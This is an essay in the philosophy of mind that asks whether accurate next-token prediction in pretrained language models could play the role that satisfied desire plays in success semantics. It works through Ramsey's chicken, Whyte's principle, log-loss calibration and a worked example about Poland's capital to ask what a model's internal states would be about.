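# Next-Token Prediction as Success: What a Pretrained Language Model's States Would Be About

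## Success semantics and models trained to predict text

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind according to which a belief is true under just those conditions in which actions based on it succeed. For example, someone who believes that a footbridge is sound walks across it. Whether the crossing succeeds depends on whether the bridge is sound, and according to the theory, this is why the belief is about the bridge's soundness. The theory goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–30). Its later defenders usually count an action as a success when it satisfies a desire.

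Developers first train a large language model, a computer system that produces text, to predict the next word in a large body of existing writing. At that stage, the model has no obvious desires, and its outputs don't affect the places and events the writing describes. But it has a standard of success, because its predictions can be more or less accurate. A natural question for success semantics is whether accurate prediction could play the role that satisfied desire plays for people and, if so, what the model's internal states would be about.

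Philosophers use "content" for what a state is about, and so for what would make it correct or incorrect. The truth condition of a state or sentence is how things must be for it to be true. For example, the truth condition of the belief that the kettle is boiling is that the kettle is boiling. Success semantics tries to explain where truth conditions come from without assuming that anything already has one.

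### From Ramsey's chicken to Whyte's principle

The founding example of success semantics takes up a few lines of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium whose first part is by Ramsey. Ramsey wanted to know what connects a belief to the things it is about, and noted that "belief" is ambiguous. We can say that a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous and mean only that it has stopped eating such caterpillars after some unpleasant experiences, without supposing that it has a sentence in its head. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is connected to the caterpillars because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous.

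Both directions of that "if, and only if" are needed. When the caterpillars are poisonous, avoiding them saves the chicken from illness. When they are harmless, the chicken misses a meal and gains nothing. Whether avoidance is useful depends on the poison rather than on other facts about the scene, such as the caterpillars' colour or the time of day, so the belief is about the poison. Ramsey then generalised this idea: if a set of actions is useful if and only if some condition p holds, one could count the actions as a belief that p. The formula allows for false beliefs, as a theory of content must. Suppose a chicken fell ill from something else and has since avoided a harmless kind of caterpillar. Its avoidance would be useful only if those caterpillars were poisonous, so it falsely believes that they are.

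Ramsey said only that this view "might well be held" about this kind of belief, and that an exact analysis would be very difficult. He wanted to discuss the beliefs that people express in words or other symbols and consciously assert or deny. For these he gave a different account, in which the thinker mentally connects names for things and has a feeling of belief towards the result. He still held that the importance of beliefs lies in their causes and especially their effects, though he admitted that his pragmatism was "very vague and undeveloped". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) describes him as a pragmatist about belief but not about truth. Usefulness helps to settle what the chicken believes, but whether that belief is true depends on whether the caterpillars are in fact poisonous.

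Ramsey limited his formula to beliefs without words, setting aside those that a thinker holds by asserting a sentence. Language models take in and produce words, but the states in question are patterns of numerical activity inside a network, which nobody asserts. They are more like whatever it is in the chicken that keeps it away from the caterpillars. Applying the formula to them would therefore stay within Ramsey's limit, although nothing he wrote shows that it would work.

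In 1990, the philosopher J. T. Whyte developed Ramsey's remark about chickens into a general theory, based on a principle that Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes as the standard statement of the view. A belief combines with a desire to cause an action. According to Whyte, the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action fulfils the desire, for any desire the belief might combine with. Whyte thus replaces Ramsey's notion of usefulness with the fulfilment of desires. Whyte also extends the idea to every belief, including those that people put into words. Nanay calls this extension a radical change from the original proposal.

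Nanay's example is the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard. Someone who believes this and wants a cookie will open the cupboard, and will get what they want if the cookies are there. The same belief leads to other actions when the desire is different. A parent who wants to keep the cookies from the children will lock the cupboard, and a host who wants them on the table will send a guest to fetch them. All these actions fulfil the desires behind them if the cookies are in the cupboard. This is why the principle covers any desire. A person who just wants something sweet could be satisfied by a bar of chocolate on the same shelf, so that success alone wouldn't settle whether the belief was about cookies or sweet things in general. The parent's and the host's desires rule out the broader interpretation.

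Replacing usefulness with desire also changes what counts as success. Someone who eats a cookie that has gone bad fulfills a desire but is worse off for it. By Whyte's standard, the action succeeded and the belief about where the cookies were was true. A standard of usefulness would count the same action as a failure and would have to take the condition of the cookies into account. So a success theory gives definite truth conditions only once it specifies what success is, and different definitions can assign different contents to the same state. Whyte's definition also needs a separate account of how desires get their content, and critics doubt that true beliefs ever guarantee success, since the cupboard may be locked.

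### How pretraining works

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The weights determine the network's output for any input, and training means adjusting them.

Before the network processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance, and *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives its usual size as between 30,000 and 100,000. The text a model trains on is called its corpus. A large model's corpus can contain trillions of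 words from websites, books, articles and computer code, according to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

One round of training starts with a stretch of text from the corpus, called the context. The network turns each token of the context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through its layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "it" can reflect which earlier noun the pronoun stands for. When researchers speak of a model's internal states, they usually mean these vectors or patterns within them. From the last layer, the network estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the context.

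Sometimes the last few words are enough for a good estimate. After "Yesterday, the weather", the word "was" is very likely, and nothing earlier in the text makes much difference. In other cases, the relevant word is much earlier. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* gives the example of a text that mentions early on that some people went to a bar. A method that used only the most recent words would lose that fact and might assign a high probability to a continuation about a three-course menu. Accurate prediction therefore depends on carrying information forward from the earlier text, and the network carries this information in its vectors.

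The training procedure then compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in the corpus. The penalty, called the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. This makes the correct token more probable in that context and the others less so (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The procedure repeats this over the whole corpus, and the weights gradually settle into values that let the model predict it well.

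Williams describes the step as an update that happens if the model's best guess was wrong. This is a fair simplification, but under log loss the weights also change when the best guess was right, because the model gave the actual token a probability below 1. The procedure scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the token that came next, so predictions are better or worse, with no threshold at which one counts as a success.

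Log loss also rewards a model for spreading its bets correctly. Suppose that a certain context occurs many times in the corpus and that "was" follows it in 80 per cent of cases and "is" in the other 20. If the model gives "was" the probability q and "is" the remainder, its average loss in that context is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

This quantity is smallest when q is 0.8, at about 0.50. A model that put 0.99 on "was" would still rank the more frequent word first, but its average loss would be about 0.93 because of the heavy penalty whenever "is" turned up. The best possible predictor therefore has probabilities that match the frequencies with which tokens follow their contexts. The same holds for longer passages. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it, so the token losses add up to minus the logarithm of the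 passage's probability. A model with a low total loss has given a high probability to the text in its corpus.

Pretraining never checks a sentence against the facts. Williams points out that if the most likely continuation is false, pretraining does nothing to discourage it. It favors true sentences only to the extent that people write them.

Once its weights are set, a model generates text by computing probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token and adds it to the context, and the model computes again. Millière and Buckner describe a model at this stage, called a pretrained or base model, as good at continuing text in plausible ways but unable to follow instructions reliably. Most people don't use base models. Developers of chat systems train them further on example conversations and then on people's ratings. In a common method, reviewers say which of two responses they prefer,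 a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. Developers also train current models on the outcomes of tasks, such as whether a program runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right.

These later stages add standards of success beyond matching a text. A reviewer who marks down a false answer is responding to the facts, or to what the reviewer believes the facts are. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely heavily on this kind of training when they argue that some language models have states that are about the world. The discussion below is about pretrained models, which are the harder case because training has rewarded them only for prediction.

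### The question and three possible answers

Can accurate next-token prediction replace desire satisfaction in Whyte's principle, and if so, what are the truth conditions of a pretrained model's states? The closest existing work starts from other theories of content. Williams starts from the view that an internal structure represents what it mirrors if the mirroring explains the system's success at some task, and so has to ask what task a model trained on text performs. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the causes and history of a model's states. Their arguments and Williams's bear on success semantics because all three authors have to say what counts as success or proper function for a system that has only ever dealt with text.

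The fact that a system was trained to predict tokens does not establish that its states can only be about tokens. Millière and Buckner warn against treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The chicken's case gives their warning some support, because Ramsey's formula yields a belief about poison even though all the chicken does is walk past certain caterpillars.

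There are three main readings of what a pretrained model's states are about. On the corpus-directed reading, their truth conditions concern what text comes next. On the source-directed reading, their truth conditions concern the writer or the situation that produced the text, such as what the writer believes or is trying to do. On the world-directed reading, at least some of the states concern the things the text describes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) makes a claim close to the source-directed reading. It argues from a mathematical analysis of next-token prediction that language models imitate the simplified picture of the world that people use in their thinking, not the world itself. This claim is about what a model learns to copy, so a further argument would have to connect it with truth conditions.

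In ordinary cases, a state that is correct about the text is also correct about the other two candidates, the writer's beliefs and the world. Someone sees rain through the window and writes "It is raining". The next word is "raining", the writer believes that it is raining, and it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain the general pattern by pointing out that people who deal with the world write the corpus, so the world leaves an imprint on the text. For the same reason, a long run of accurate predictions is little evidence by itself for which reading is right. The cases that can separate the readings are those in which the text doesn't match the writer's beliefs, or those beliefs don't match the world. If the writer's finger slips and the page reads "It is training", a state that favoured "raining" was wrong about the text but may have been right about the writer and the weather. Williams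 imagines Poland moving its capital to Kraków before most people have heard the news. A state that led a model to predict "Warsaw" could then be correct about the text and the writer's beliefs but false about Poland.

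## Can accurate prediction do the work of a satisfied desire?

For comparison, Whyte's theory can be reconstructed as giving satisfied desires four roles. They supply a standard of success that doesn't depend on what a belief means. They narrow down what the belief is about, because one belief can serve many different desires. They tie success to action, because the believer's actions help satisfy the desire. And they make the believer more likely to act the same way again. The question is how many of these roles a low log loss can fill.

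### Defining success without meaning

Whyte explains what a belief is about through the fulfilment of desires, but the contents of desires need explaining too. A natural way to do this is to reverse the principle and say that a desire is for whatever its actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. The contents of beliefs then depend on the contents of desires, and vice versa. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism*, compares this account to a single equation with two unknowns.

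Suppose Ana opens a cupboard. We might say that she wants cookies and believes there are cookies in the cupboard, or that she wants batteries and believes there are batteries in it. On either description, if her belief is true, opening the cupboard gets her what she wants. Papineau points out that the two principles still hold if we swap what a person's beliefs and desires are about, as long as we make the same swap in both. Something other than these principles therefore has to settle what Ana wants.

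Whyte's 1991 solution was to start with "basic" desires, whose contents don't depend on beliefs. A basic desire is for whatever would end it in a way that makes the person more likely to repeat the behaviour that brought it about. Chandler's *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (2006) gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and finds some in the fridge. Getting the chocolate ends the desire and makes a trip to the fridge more likely the next time the desire comes up.

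Both conditions matter. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that a desire is for whatever ends it, but a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food without satisfying it. Sour milk doesn't encourage anyone to drink it again when hungry, so the second condition excludes it. Some desires also seem to survive being satisfied, as when someone drinks the cup of tea they wanted and then wants more. According to *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017), Whyte replies that the first desire has gone and a new one, for a second cup, has replaced it.

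Imitation cherries were a harder case for Whyte. Someone who wants real cherries but can't tell them from good imitations will be content with the imitations and go back to the same seller. By Whyte's test, this person's desire was for either real or imitation cherries. Whyte therefore added that the test applies under normal conditions. He settled on counting an outcome only if it would still end the desire and reinforce the behaviour however much the person's senses improved. He couldn't define normal conditions as those under which only real fulfilment ends the desire, because that would assume what he was trying to explain. He couldn't define them as the usual conditions either, because people might usually be mistaken.

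The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that the account is circular, because we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming what the person wants. Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious, since an improvement could simply be an ability to tell more things apart, but he accepts that the problem comes back. It is hard to say why telling cherries from imitations bears on a desire for cherries, and seeing microscopic events doesn't, without mentioning cherries. Sharper senses might also change what the person wants, for example by giving them a taste for only one variety.

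Shojaeenejad's own repair starts with desires closer to the body, such as a desire for the taste of chocolate rather than for chocolate itself. An imitation with the same taste fulfils this desire completely, so there is no need to appeal to normal conditions. These desires give truth conditions to the beliefs that combine with them, those beliefs give content to further desires, and so on.

Chandler raises a problem for any plan of this kind. Suppose we know what one basic desire is for and want to work out the content of a belief that combines with it. Whyte's principle covers every desire the belief might combine with. If it can combine with other desires, we can't apply the principle, because we don't yet know what those desires are for. If it can't, we can apply the principle, but we can't then use the belief to explain any other desire. Either way, the contents of the remaining desires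 stay unexplained. Explaining the contents in layers may avoid the problem, but only if a belief's content depends at each stage on the desires already explained. That would mean giving up Whyte's requirement that the principle hold for every desire.

Papineau avoids the difficulty by explaining all desires in the same way. On his account, a desire is for the result that it has the biological purpose of producing, and something has a purpose if selection, through evolution or an individual's learning, kept it or things of its kind because of what they did. He also argues against using reinforcement as the general test. He has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but has never come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. People can work out what to do, so success need not strengthen the means they used.

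Log loss involves no such circle, because computing it requires only the network's probabilities and the identity of the next token. Nobody can read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, but a programmer could train a network to predict the next sign in its inscriptions and compute the loss exactly. The standard for successful prediction therefore doesn't presuppose what the network's internal states are about.

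Accurate prediction also avoids the problem of imitation cherries, because matching the token in the file, even a misprint, is both what reinforces the model and what counts as success. In this respect, it is more like the taste of chocolate than chocolate itself. It may also have a similar drawback. If a computer fed the right sensations to a brain in a vat, a theory based on sensations would imply that the brain's simplest perceptual states are about the computer's program. A theory based on matching tokens might likewise imply that a model's states are only about text.

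Low loss can be a standard of success for a model even if only its developers care about it. We readily apply many standards like this. A heart can pump well or badly without caring whether it does, because evolution kept hearts that pumped. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can create standards in a similar way, since training a network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects. His notion of a standard allows for doing better or worse, so log loss can qualify even though it comes in degrees. Prediction therefore does the first job well, arguably better than the desires Whyte started with.

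### One goal and many contexts

In the example of the cookies in the cupboard, we needed to consider several people's desires to see what their shared belief was about. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) includes this variety in the principle itself, stating that a true belief guarantees success whatever desires motivate the action.

During pretraining, a model is always scored in the same way. If it has a goal, the goal is to predict whatever comes next, and this stays the same whether the right answer is "cupboard" or "drawer". A desire specifies beforehand what would satisfy it. Someone who wants a cookie, for example, is looking for a cookie before opening any doors. The model has to find out what the target token is, so that token can't also be the goal that guides the search.

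A creature with only one goal could still use information. Papineau imagines "super-rational" beings who want only to pass on their genes and always choose the action most likely to do so, given the information they have. Evolution instead gave people short-term goals, such as warmth and food, which vary because different results are suitable at different times. The imagined beings would still need to keep track of where the food was. So it makes sense to ask what their states are about, but the answer can't depend on varied desires, because they have none.

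This also makes Chandler's dilemma easier to handle for a single-goal system, because it has no other desires whose contents we would need to know before applying Whyte's principle, or would still need to explain afterwards. But the system loses the means of telling apart conditions that make no difference to its one goal.

A possible reply, which none of these authors makes, is that varied contexts could do what varied desires do. Suppose that a story has said where the cookies are, and that some internal state of the model makes "cupboard" a likely next word in each of the following passages:

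- The child wanted something sweet, so she went to the
- Her father didn't want her to eat the cookies before dinner, so he locked the
- The host wanted the cookies on the table and sent a guest to the

If the state were about sweet things in general, it would be correct in a version of the story where someone has moved the cookies to a drawer and left a bar of chocolate in the cupboard. "Cupboard" might then be right in the first passage, but the next word in the other two would probably be "drawer". For all three predictions to be correct, the cookies have to be in the cupboard. The corpus describes people with many different desires, and predicting what they do next requires some of the distinctions they would need to act.

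Success semantics already relies on variation of this kind. An action usually depends on several beliefs, so its success doesn't show what any one of them contributed. The standard solution, as Nanay describes it, is to compare several actions that share one belief. If the first action depends on beliefs B1, B2 and B3, the second on B1, B4 and B5, and the third on B1, B6 and B7, we can treat them as simultaneous equations and solve for B1. The other beliefs change from one equation to the next, so a single goal doesn't prevent this method from working. In a language model, the equivalent of those other beliefs would be other states that the context produces, such as one that carries the father's wish to keep the cookies for later.

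But the reply succeeds only in part, because changing the context can separate only those conditions that lead to different text. If the story were a true account of an actual kitchen, except that the writer had confused the cupboard with the drawer, all three predictions of "cupboard" would still be accurate. A real child who relied on the story would find no cookies, and her failure would show the difference between what the story says and where the cookies are. Whyte's agents have desires that only the actual cookies can satisfy, but a model in pretraining is never scored on where the cookies are. Changing the context can therefore narrow a state's content a great deal, but it tests that content only against text.

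### Succeeding without causing the result

When a desire brings about its own satisfaction, it does so through an action. In Papineau's outline of this kind of explanation, a person wants a result, believes that some behaviour will produce it, and gets the result because the belief is true. The behaviour is essential to the explanation. If a stranger happened to deliver cookies while Ana was reaching for the cupboard, her desire would be satisfied, but her belief about the cupboard would have played no part.

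The next token of a training text is already in the file when the model makes its prediction. As Butlin points out, the model's outputs during training have no effect on its later inputs, whether the procedure picks stretches of text at random or goes through the corpus in order. So if success is the appearance of a certain token, the prediction doesn't help to bring it about.

Betting suggests a reply, again one that is not in these sources. A bet on a horse doesn't make it run faster, but if the horse wins, the bet is a cause of the bettor's win, which is a separate event. Similarly, the model's output doesn't cause the next token, but the loss depends on both the output and that token.

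The comparison with betting can be made exact. Suppose that a bookmaker takes bets on whether the next token will be "was" or "is" and pays back double the amount placed on the right one. In every round, the bettor stakes everything, putting a fraction q on "was" and the rest on "is". If "was" comes next, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 2q. On a logarithmic scale, the change is

log(2q) = log 2 + log q = log 2 − (log loss).

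The same holds for "is", with 1 − q in place of q. After n rounds, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth has changed by n log 2 minus the total loss, so a lower loss means more money. In the earlier case, where "was" follows 80 per cent of the time, a bettor who puts 80 per cent of their money on "was" each round gains about 21 per cent a round over a long series, while one who puts 99 per cent on it loses about 21 per cent a round.

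Ordinary actions also usually rely on facts they don't produce. Someone who opens a cupboard to get cookies succeeds because the cookies are already there. In Whyte's principle, a fact of this kind is what makes the belief behind the action true. For a language model, the next token corresponds to the cookies' being in the cupboard, and low loss corresponds to getting them. So a model's inability to influence the text is no objection to treating its predictions as successes.

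It is harder to say what the model gains. A bettor wants money, which is useful for other things, including further bets. Without the payout, the bettor is just a person silently guessing the winner. The guess can be right, but calling it successful seems to add nothing to calling it correct. The theory may therefore be trivial for a state whose only effect is to raise the probability of "cupboard", since such a state would be correct exactly when "cupboard" came next. The theory has more to explain when one state contributes to many different predictions, as in the story of the cookies, because the condition that makes those predictions accurate is not simply the appearance of a particular word.

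Butlin's distinction between two kinds of learning shows more precisely what is missing. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs change the situation it faces next, and its rewards can depend on a series of outputs. It may learn to do something that brings no reward now because doing so makes a larger reward possible later. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the outputs don't affect later inputs. Butlin holds that reinforcement learning can produce agents and supervised learning can't, and puts pretrained language models in the supervised group.

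Butlin even excludes most systems that learn to solve "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a system tries several options to find out which brings the most reward. Each choice brings a reward but leaves the system in the same situation as before, so there are no later effects to exploit. By this standard, a series of separate winning bets wouldn't be enough to make a system an agent. If the actions in Whyte's principle have to be an agent's actions in Butlin's sense, the comparison with betting doesn't help.

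Butlin also discusses a system that learns by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The copy makes the same moves, but its training did not depend on what the moves achieve. Text prediction has many similar cases. For example, a model might learn from records of chess games to predict the next move. If a player blundered and lost, the model's prediction succeeds when it gives the blunder a high probability, even though the blunder failed as an attempt to win. So predictions can succeed, but their success is different from that of the people whose actions the text records. The betting reply supports only the weaker claim that a model's output contributes to its success.

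### Reinforcement, during training and afterwards

On Whyte's account, basic desires have their contents partly because satisfying them changes what the person does next time. Training also changes the model's behaviour, after each batch of text. Papineau's example of the corner shop has no clear equivalent here, because the model has no separate process of deliberation that could leave its habits unchanged.

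The adjustment of the weights doesn't work quite like the reinforcement Whyte describes. The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the network gives the actual next token probability p, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as that token's score rises, so the rate is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The pressure for change is therefore strongest after a bad prediction and nearly absent after an excellent one, whereas a rat that succeeds in getting food by pressing a lever becomes more likely to press it again.

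The network also doesn't need to produce the right answer before it can learn from it, because the training text supplies the correct token whatever the network predicted. The rat, by contrast, must press the lever to discover what happens. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has denied that supervised learning occurs in nature. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, agrees that it doesn't occur in its literal form, but treats animal conditioning and language model training as related kinds of learning because both make gradual adjustments in response to feedback. He suggests that natural processes may turn learning problems into supervised ones.

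Pretraining resembles reinforcement closely enough for success semantics in one respect. Whyte needed reinforcement so that outcomes, rather than meanings, would pick out what a desire is for. In pretraining, the loss determines which dispositions survive, and it does so without reference to meaning. A disposition that reliably lowers the loss tends to stay, even though each success has little effect by itself. But nothing in training matches the other half of Whyte's test, in which satisfaction ends the desire. After a perfect prediction, the next token arrives and the procedure scores the model as before. One could say, as Whyte did about the second cup of tea, that each token brings a new desire, but the only reason to say so would be to save the comparison.

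When developers stop training a model, they usually fix its weights, and the model can then run without anything computing a loss. One way to explain how its predictions could still succeed or fail is to ask what would happen if training continued. Shojaeenejad stresses that Whyte's reinforcement is hypothetical in this way, so a desire can be for food even if the person never eats again, because food would have ended the desire and reinforced the behaviour. A person's tendency to learn like this is built in, but a model with fixed weights would change only if someone connected it to the training software again. The hypothetical test would then describe the model and the software together.

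The other explanation is historical. On Papineau's view, a thing's purposes come from the process that selected it, so they remain after that process ends. Butlin similarly argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after its developers freeze it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. By the same reasoning, a frozen language model's dispositions could keep the function of predicting text. This explanation is better here because it doesn't require the model to keep learning. It leaves open whether such a history also gives content to the model's inner states.

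Even so, a standard inherited from training needs a text to check predictions against. If someone gives a frozen base model a newspaper article, we can compare its probabilities with the actual words, and the predictions succeed or fail as they did in training. When the model generates text, there is no separate text to compare its probabilities with. Suppose it gives "was" a probability of 0.6 and the software samples tokens from the model's probabilities. "Was" will then follow in about 60 per cent of such cases, and had the probability been 0.3, it would have followed in about 30 per cent. The model's probabilities match the frequencies of its own output whatever they are. If we counted this as accurate prediction, a model could never be badly calibrated about the text it generates.

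In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton said that language models have no "ground truth" because they don't predict what will happen next in a conversation. Patel replied that a model will answer if asked what the user is likely to say. Sutton's remark doesn't apply to pretraining, where the next token in the file provides a ground truth, though the model's outputs don't affect the text. His remark is more persuasive about generation, where the model's output affects what comes next but there is nothing independent of that output to check its accuracy against. When a person who wants a cookie opens the cupboard, the action affects what happens next, and there is also a definite, independent standard of success.

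### Whyte's role and Ramsey's

Accurate prediction doesn't fill the role that Whyte gave to satisfied desires. Whyte's principle covers any desire a belief might combine with. It may literally fit a pretrained model whose only goal is accurate prediction, since there is just one case to cover, but it becomes much less informative. The variety of desires did much to narrow a belief's content, and beliefs about things, rather than about descriptions of them, also depend on that variety. Varied contexts make up for part of the loss, but as a substitute for desires rather than as desires themselves.

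Ramsey's formula requires less. His chicken avoids certain caterpillars, and the avoidance is useful if and only if they are poisonous. The formula needs only a set of actions and a condition on which their usefulness depends. The chicken doesn't need other desires that the same belief could serve, and success doesn't have to end a desire. A model's predictions can take the place of the actions. As with the bet, the output contributes to the result without causing the fact that the result depends on.

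It is less obvious that accuracy is a kind of usefulness. Avoiding poison is good for the chicken, but a low loss isn't good for a model in any comparable sense. Ramsey didn't define "useful", and if it means beneficial to whatever performs the action, his formula doesn't extend to pretraining. Papineau's idea of selection gives the word another meaning, in which an effect of a disposition is useful if evolution or learning kept the disposition because of that effect. Accurate prediction is useful only in this second sense, whereas avoiding poisonous caterpillars is useful in both. On this reading, accuracy can replace usefulness in Ramsey's formula, and the truth condition of a model's state would be whatever condition makes the predictions based on that state accurate.

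## What a model's states would be about if accurate prediction is success

Suppose a pretrained model is processing the words "The capital of Poland is", and some pattern in its vectors makes "Warsaw" its best guess for the next token. (For simplicity, assume that each city's name is a single token.) If we replace actions with predictions and usefulness with accuracy in Ramsey's formula, the pattern's truth condition is whatever makes this prediction accurate, which is that the next token is "Warsaw". This is the simplest form of the corpus-directed reading.

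A more natural candidate for the truth condition is that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but this is neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction to be accurate. If the text is a transcript of a quiz in which a contestant gives the wrong city, the prediction is inaccurate even though Warsaw is the capital. The prediction can also be accurate when Warsaw is not the capital, if the capital has moved and the writer hasn't heard. The writer's belief doesn't match perfectly either, because people who believe that Warsaw is the capital sometimes write something else, such as when a novelist writes a line for an ignorant character.

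This result is nearly trivial for a pattern that only predicts one word in one sentence, but a pattern that contributes to many predictions has a more interesting truth condition. Suppose the same pattern also makes "Warsaw" likely after "The Polish parliament meets in", and "Mazovia" likely after "The Polish capital lies in the region of". These predictions are accurate if writers use "Warsaw" and "the Polish capital" for the same place and describe that place consistently. This condition concerns a large body of writing, and a model could get it wrong in many passages at once. But the condition would also hold in a world without Poland if people there wrote the same things.

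### Predictions that are probabilities

A model outputs a probability for every token, so "the next token is 'Warsaw'" can't fully describe what its states would be about. Consider an invented corpus in which "The capital of Poland is" occurs 1,000 times. "Warsaw" follows it 950 times, "Kraków" 30 times, perhaps in historical novels and wrong quiz answers, and "a" 20 times, as in "a large city". One model's probabilities match these shares, while another model swaps the probabilities of the two cities.

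| Next token | Occurrences | Matching model's probability | Loss each time | Swapped model's probability | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | 950 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| "Kraków" | 30 | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "a" | 20 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Mean over 1,000 | | | 0.23 | | 3.41 |

The losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the exponential of the mean loss as an effective number of options. For the matching model this number is about 1.3, only slightly above the minimum of 1, which would mean it predicted every token correctly with certainty. The swapped model has the same loss as one that assigns equal probability to 30 tokens, including the correct one.

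No other set of probabilities would beat the matching model. Write p for a token's share of the occurrences and q for the probability that a model gives it, so that the mean loss is −Σ p log q. The logarithm of a number x is never greater than x − 1, and therefore

Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0.

So −Σ p log q is at least −Σ p log p, the loss of a model whose probabilities equal the shares. The two are equal only if q equals p for every token.

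For any single text, though, 0.95 is never the best probability to give "Warsaw". If the next token is "Warsaw", a probability of 1 would have had a lower loss. If it is "Kraków", a lower probability for "Warsaw" would have had a lower loss, provided it left more for "Kraków". A probability of 0.95 is best only across all such contexts, so a state that produces it is successful because "Warsaw" follows them 95 per cent of the time. The truth condition is now about a frequency rather than one token. A text that continues with "Kraków" doesn't show that the state was false, because the state is correct only if some texts don't continue with "Warsaw".

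If an exact match were required, almost every state of a real network would fail. But small mismatches raise the loss only slightly. A model that gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.94 and "Kraków" 0.04 would have a mean loss only about 0.0014 nats above the minimum. It therefore makes more sense to call such states more or less accurate than to call them true or false.

The 0.95 is the probability the model gives to "Warsaw" as the next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* rejects interpreting token probabilities as the model's confidence that a statement is true, such as that Warsaw is the capital. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a probability of 0.95 happen 95% of the time. Log loss pushes a model towards calibration about which token comes next. Whether the statement is true is a separate event, so even a perfectly calibrated model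 can give a high probability to a false statement if people often write it.

Real networks seem to come fairly close to this kind of calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect it. If multiplying all of a model's larger probabilities by the same factor and then rescaling the total to 1 would lower the loss, training hasn't reached even a local minimum, and further training will tend to make that change in a sufficiently flexible network. The paper reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

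The GPT-4 result fits both the corpus-directed and the world-directed reading. The model's probability for an answer was a good guide to whether the answer was correct, which is some reason to connect its states with truth. But texts that set out a multiple-choice question and then answer it presumably give the right letter most of the time. Where they do, a model that is calibrated about the next token will also be calibrated about the correct answer. To decide between the readings, we need a case in which the usual text and the correct answer differ.

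### When the true answer predicts badly

In Williams's example, Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków and nobody retrains the model, which still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now a failure if the model's task is to name capitals, but it is still a success if the task is to predict the most likely next token, because most people go on writing "Warsaw" for a while.

As long as people write the three continuations in the old proportions, the model that still favours "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland's capital but predicts new text much better than the model with the cities swapped, which has the capital right. With the invented numbers, their mean losses are 0.23 and 3.41 respectively.

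Further training on this text would even remove the correct answer. Under log loss, the average pressure on a token's score in the last layer equals the token's share of the occurrences minus its current probability. For the swapped model, this is 0.95 − 0.03, or 0.92, in favour of "Warsaw", and 0.92 against "Kraków". The pressure would reverse only when writers changed what they wrote. If "a" kept its 2 per cent, the swapped model would predict better than the other once "Kraków" passed 49 per cent and became more common than "Warsaw". The date the capital moved does not affect this calculation.

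Williams's example doesn't show which task a pretrained model has. We can describe what language models do in terms of meaning, such as translating or answering questions, or purely in terms of tokens, and an output can succeed under one description and fail under the other. Williams chooses between the descriptions by looking at the history of the behaviour. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped establish or maintain the behaviour that produces them. This can happen through natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to the survival of a single organism.

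A frog, for example, snaps at small black things that fly past. The habit persisted because those things were usually flies, and flies are nutritious, so a frog that swallows a pellet has failed even though the pellet was small, black and flying. Williams then asks what corresponds to nutrition in pretraining. It can't be truth, because pretraining isn't affected by whether a likely continuation is false, and he concludes that a purely pretrained model's task is to produce probable text.

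In a variation on his case, people in two worlds have written exactly the same corpus. The capital of Poland is Warsaw in one world and Kraków in the other, where the government has kept the move secret. If developers in both worlds start with the same weights and go through the corpus in the same order, they will compute the same losses and end up with the same network. The losses therefore could not give the network's states different truth conditions in the two worlds. A theory of content could still assign different truth conditions based on what caused people to write as they did, but it would then be using more than predictive success.

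Williams's conclusion is about the whole system's task, and he allows that a model could represent the real capitals as an intermediate step towards producing probable text.

### The octopus and the word "belief"

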